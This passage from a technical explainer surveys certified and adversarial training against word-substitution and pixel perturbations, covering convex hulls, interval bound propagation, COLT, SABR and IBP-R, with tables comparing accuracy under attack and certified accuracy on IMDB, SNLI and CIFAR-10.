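Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, used the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the vectors. Every point in it is a mixture

w₁v₁ + … + w_T v_T, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_T = 1,

where v₁, …, v_T are the vectors of the permitted choices. An adversary adjusts the weights in ten gradient steps to raise the loss, and training then lowers the loss on the mixtures it found. Most mixtures correspond to no word, so the adversary pays a penalty for spreading its weight over several. Adding the penalty raised one network's accuracy under attack from 61.6% to 75.7%, which suggests that training on unreal mixtures had been a poor use of effort.

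Suppose a word has three choices, with vectors (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The box extends to (2, 2) and has an area of 4, while the hull is a triangle with an area of 1.5. Both contain all three choices and both methods let each word vary separately, so every permitted text lies inside both domains. The hull contains fewer points that match no permitted text.

The table compares the two on IMDB and SNLI. In SNLI, the model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, and the attacker may change only the second. The genetic attack breeds altered texts over 40 rounds, and PWWS replaces the most influential words first.

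| Task and network | Defence | No attack | Genetic attack | PWWS | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Box, with bounds | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Hull, with search | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% | none |
| IMDB, recurrent (LSTM) | Box, with bounds | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| IMDB, recurrent (LSTM) | Hull, with search | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% | none |
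| SNLI, summed word vectors | Box, with bounds | 79.4% | 75.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | Hull, with search | 77.2% | 76.3% | 75.1% | none |
| SNLI, attention | Box, with bounds | 77.1% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 72.4% |
| SNLI, attention | Hull, with search | 76.3% | 74.5% | 72.8% | none |

Dong and colleagues used the same substitutes, network designs and genetic attack as the earlier paper, though the two teams may have tested on different samples of 1,000 IMDB reviews. Their defence did better in every comparison under attack. But we know that between 74.2% and 75.0% of the test reviews withstand every permitted substitution for the box-trained convolutional network, while for the hull-trained LSTM we know only from the published figures that the share is between 0% and 79.0%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack.

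In every box row, accuracy under PWWS is lower than certified accuracy, which should be a lower bound on accuracy under attack. This is probably because the certificates cover only substitutions that a language model finds plausible in context. Dong and colleagues applied that filter to the genetic attack but not to PWWS, so PWWS could use words outside the certified set.

A cruder defence gives a guarantee without any relaxation by representing a word and all its substitutes with the same vector, so that no substitution can change the classifier's answer. Dong and colleagues report that this gives 71.3% accuracy on IMDB with or without an attack, which is higher than the certified accuracy of the box-trained LSTM and three points lower than that of the convolutional network. But chains of near-synonyms connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues calculated that 19,122 words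 in a vocabulary of 50,000 would end up in one group, including "good", "bad" and "terrible".

### A convex hull with bounds

Dong and colleagues could not offer certificates because they only searched the hull, not because hulls are unsuitable for proofs. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, computed bounds over one. They allowed up to δ changes to a text. To build the hull, they took every version with a single change and moved it δ times as far from the original, x₀. With δ = 2, a text with changes d₁ and d₂ is

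x₀ + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x₀ + 2d₁) + ½(x₀ + 2d₂),

which is the midpoint between two corners, so the hull contains it. A linear function reaches its maximum over a hull at one of the corners. Running each corner through the first layer therefore gives valid ranges for that layer, and interval bounds take care of the rest.

Many of their test sentences were short enough to try every permitted version, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence. They could therefore compare the results of an attack with the truth. These are the accuracies of two networks that classify film-review sentences with up to three keyboard typos:

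| Training | No typos | Under the HotFlip attack | On every permitted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Against the interval bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The attack overstated the first network's robustness by 49 points. With synonyms instead of typos, a sentence had at most 5,136 versions and the overstatement was about 2 points. IMDB reviews have far more versions than the sentences in either test, but Dong and colleagues tested with attacks they had not used in training, so their figures may be less misleading than the 74.9% here.

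Training also determines whether the bound is useful. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network on randomly altered texts. It withstood the genetic attack on 35.2% of reviews, but interval bounds certified 0.3%. Huang and colleagues certified more sentences when they started from word vectors in which synonyms lie closer together, because the hulls were smaller.

### COLT: latent attacks inside a region that covers the real states

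COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training) combines a latent adversary with a verifier for image classifiers. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) describes the adversary as searching a convex relaxation for points that would make verification fail.

For each training image and layer, COLT computes a region intended to contain every latent state that a permitted change to the image can produce. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which reuses the procedure, gives the region as all points c + Ae, a shape called a zonotope, where c is the centre, A is a matrix, and each entry of e ranges from −1 to 1.

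The earlier network s(x) = 10 · ReLU(a + b − 0.9), with a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and x from −1 to 1, shows how such a region arises. Enclosing each inner ReLU between two parallel lines gives

a = x/2 + δ₁ and b = −x/2 + δ₂, with δ₁ and δ₂ each between 0 and 0.5.

Every real state fits, including (1, 0), which comes from x = 1 with δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.5. Because a + b = δ₁ + δ₂ is at most 1, the constraints exclude the impossible state (1, 1), which loosened the interval bound.

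Training then goes through the network in stages, with an objective that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write out in full:

1. Train the whole network against PGD attacks on the images.
2. Freeze the first layer and compute the region of its possible outputs for each image.
3. Search that region for latent states with a high loss, and train the remaining layers on them.
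4. Freeze the next layer and repeat.

Each stage phases in its new loss and penalizes uncertain neurons in the next layer. The penalty is the sum of ReLU(−l) · ReLU(k) over neurons whose inputs range from l to k. A neuron with a range from −1 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, one with a range from −0.1 to 1.9 adds 0.19, and one that cannot switch on or off adds nothing.

The latent search in step 3 can miss the worst case, so it does not prove a bound. In the example, a search from the centre of the region starts where the score is flat and never moves. The inequality a + b ≤ 1 does prove that s ≤ 1, as it did with triangles. COLT's training regions may also miss some real states, because the method estimates some of the ranges with random projections to save time.

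The guarantee comes from a separate verifier that checks the finished network. According to the notes published with the code for *COLT* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020), checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days. COLT reached a certified accuracy of 60.5% against changes of two brightness levels, with an ordinary accuracy of 78.4%. The best competing results at the time were 54.0% certified accuracy and 71.5% ordinary accuracy. The standard network in the 2026 competition beat both of COLT's figures at the same perturbation size.

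### Strong latent attacks and loose regions

*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) introduced AdvIBP, a method that trains on attacks and interval bounds together. The paper also identifies a weakness in latent attacks like COLT's. The adversary easily finds strong attacks in a loose region, but training on them alone does not guarantee tighter bounds.

The example shows why both can be true. Over the full square, most random starts lead a search to the impossible state (1, 1). In the tighter region, only 2% of random choices of δ₁ and δ₂ have a nonzero slope. Training the later layers to tolerate (1, 1) does not shrink the region, because the region depends on the frozen layers. It also need not narrow the ranges of later neurons. COLT's penalty on uncertain neurons acts on those ranges directly.

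The stronger adversary implied by a convex verifier also perturbs latent states. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) describes the relaxed problem as an attack on a linear network, in which the adversary adds limited perturbations to the input and the intermediate layers. The numbers δ₁ and δ₂ above are perturbations of this kind.

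In the verifier, the limits on each perturbation come from the network's weights and are wide enough to cover every real state, whereas in latent adversarial training the developer picks ε by trial and error.

Zhu and colleagues use the attack on the linear network to measure how loose a bound is. They run the real network on the input from the best relaxed attack and compare the two scores. If the scores match, the bound is exact. In the example, δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.5 with x = 1 is a best relaxed attack, and the real network also scores 1 on that input. Training networks to reduce such mismatches raised certified accuracy in all their experiments.

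### Training on part of the input set

Early certified training, such as that of Wong and Kolter, minimised a bound over the whole set of permitted inputs. With loose bounds, much of the training then goes into suppressing failures that cannot happen, and accuracy suffers. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, deliberately bound the loss over only a small part of the set. Their method, SABR, works as follows:

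1. Use PGD to find a permitted input with a high loss.
2. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1, and take a box around that input with λ times the radius of the full set.
3. Shift the box, if necessary, so that it lies inside the full set.
4. Compute interval bounds over the small box and train on the resulting loss.

With λ = 1 this is ordinary certified training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

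In the earlier example s(x), with λ = 0.1, the small box runs from 0.8 to 1 if PGD finds x = 1. In that box, b is zero and a is at most 1, so interval bounds give s ≤ 1, which is exact. Over the full range from −1 to 1, they gave 11. But if PGD gets stuck at its starting point x = 0, the box runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and the bound is 0, although the true maximum is 1. The calculation in step 4 is valid for the small box but can be wrong for the full set, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge.

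The smaller box leaves out almost all of the full box's volume. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so even a box 90% as wide in every dimension fills less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of that volume. SABR relies on PGD to place the smaller box near the worst inputs.

In return, the bounds become much tighter. In measurements by Müller and colleagues, most linear and convolutional layers widened intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. They also proved that if the inputs to a ReLU layer are more often negative than positive, as they tend to be in trained networks, halving the width of the input boxes more than halves the average output width. SABR improved on earlier certified training methods in both ordinary and certified accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The certified figures come from MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that covers the full set.

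De Palma and colleagues instead enlarged the set during training. Their method, IBP-R, attacks images with changes at least 1.6 times as large as those the network must withstand, and penalises the area of the ReLU triangles. A branch-and-bound verifier then checks the original set. On CIFAR-10, with changes of two brightness levels, it certified 61.97% of images on average. The networks classified 66.39% correctly under attack, so about 4% of images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Training took less than a third as long as COLT's.

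### When an unsound step is allowed

COLT's training regions may be too small to give sound bounds, SABR's certainly are, and IBP-R trains on points found by a search. None of this weakens their certificates, because a certificate is a proof about the finished weights, regardless of how they were trained. A developer can therefore train with an unsound relaxation, provided that a sound verifier then checks the finished network over the whole set that the claim covers.

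The same shortcut can be harmless in training but invalidate the check. If a verifier took its activation ranges from COLT's random projections, one range that was too narrow could lead it to certify a false claim. A low SABR training loss is also not a certificate, even though it is computed with interval arithmetic. If the developer fine-tunes the network after the check, the new weights need to be checked too.

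Making a network easy to check can make it less accurate. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compares four certified training methods with adversarial training. It uses the AutoAttack ensemble to estimate robust error, the share of images that the network misclassifies under some permitted change. The table shows how much worse the best certified method could be than adversarial training.

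| Task | Extra error without an attack | Extra error under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | up to 25 points | up to 15 points |
| TinyImageNet | up to 35 points | up to 20 points |

On handwritten digits with small changes to every pixel, the best certified method had lower error under attack than adversarial training. AutoAttack can miss failures, so the adversarially trained networks may be less robust than they appear. Still, a developer who insists on a certificate may get a network that fails more often. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute much of the gap to uncertain neurons, which COLT and IBP-R penalise, but their comparison did not include COLT, IBP-R or SABR.

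### Bounds for language models

For language models, the bound has been much harder to scale than the enlarged domain. Dong and colleagues applied their search to BERT, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters. Accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 92.2% to 77.5%.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on the same model, BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. The growth rates that Müller and colleagues measured on image networks illustrate the scale of the problem. If each layer widened an interval tenfold and the following ReLU halved it, twelve layers would widen it 5¹², or about 240 million, times. The 2022 paper's own method, CISS, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word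 substitutions, about 7 points more than the next best method on each.

These certificates concern a classifier's choice of label. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful for models that generate text, such as translation systems.

The 2026 proofs over embeddings and latent states described earlier are also limited. The competition's sentence benchmark excludes the model that turns sentences into embeddings from the proof, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* stops at attention in GPT-2's second layer. A developer could not use either kind of proof to determine what a chatbot trained against latent attacks might write.
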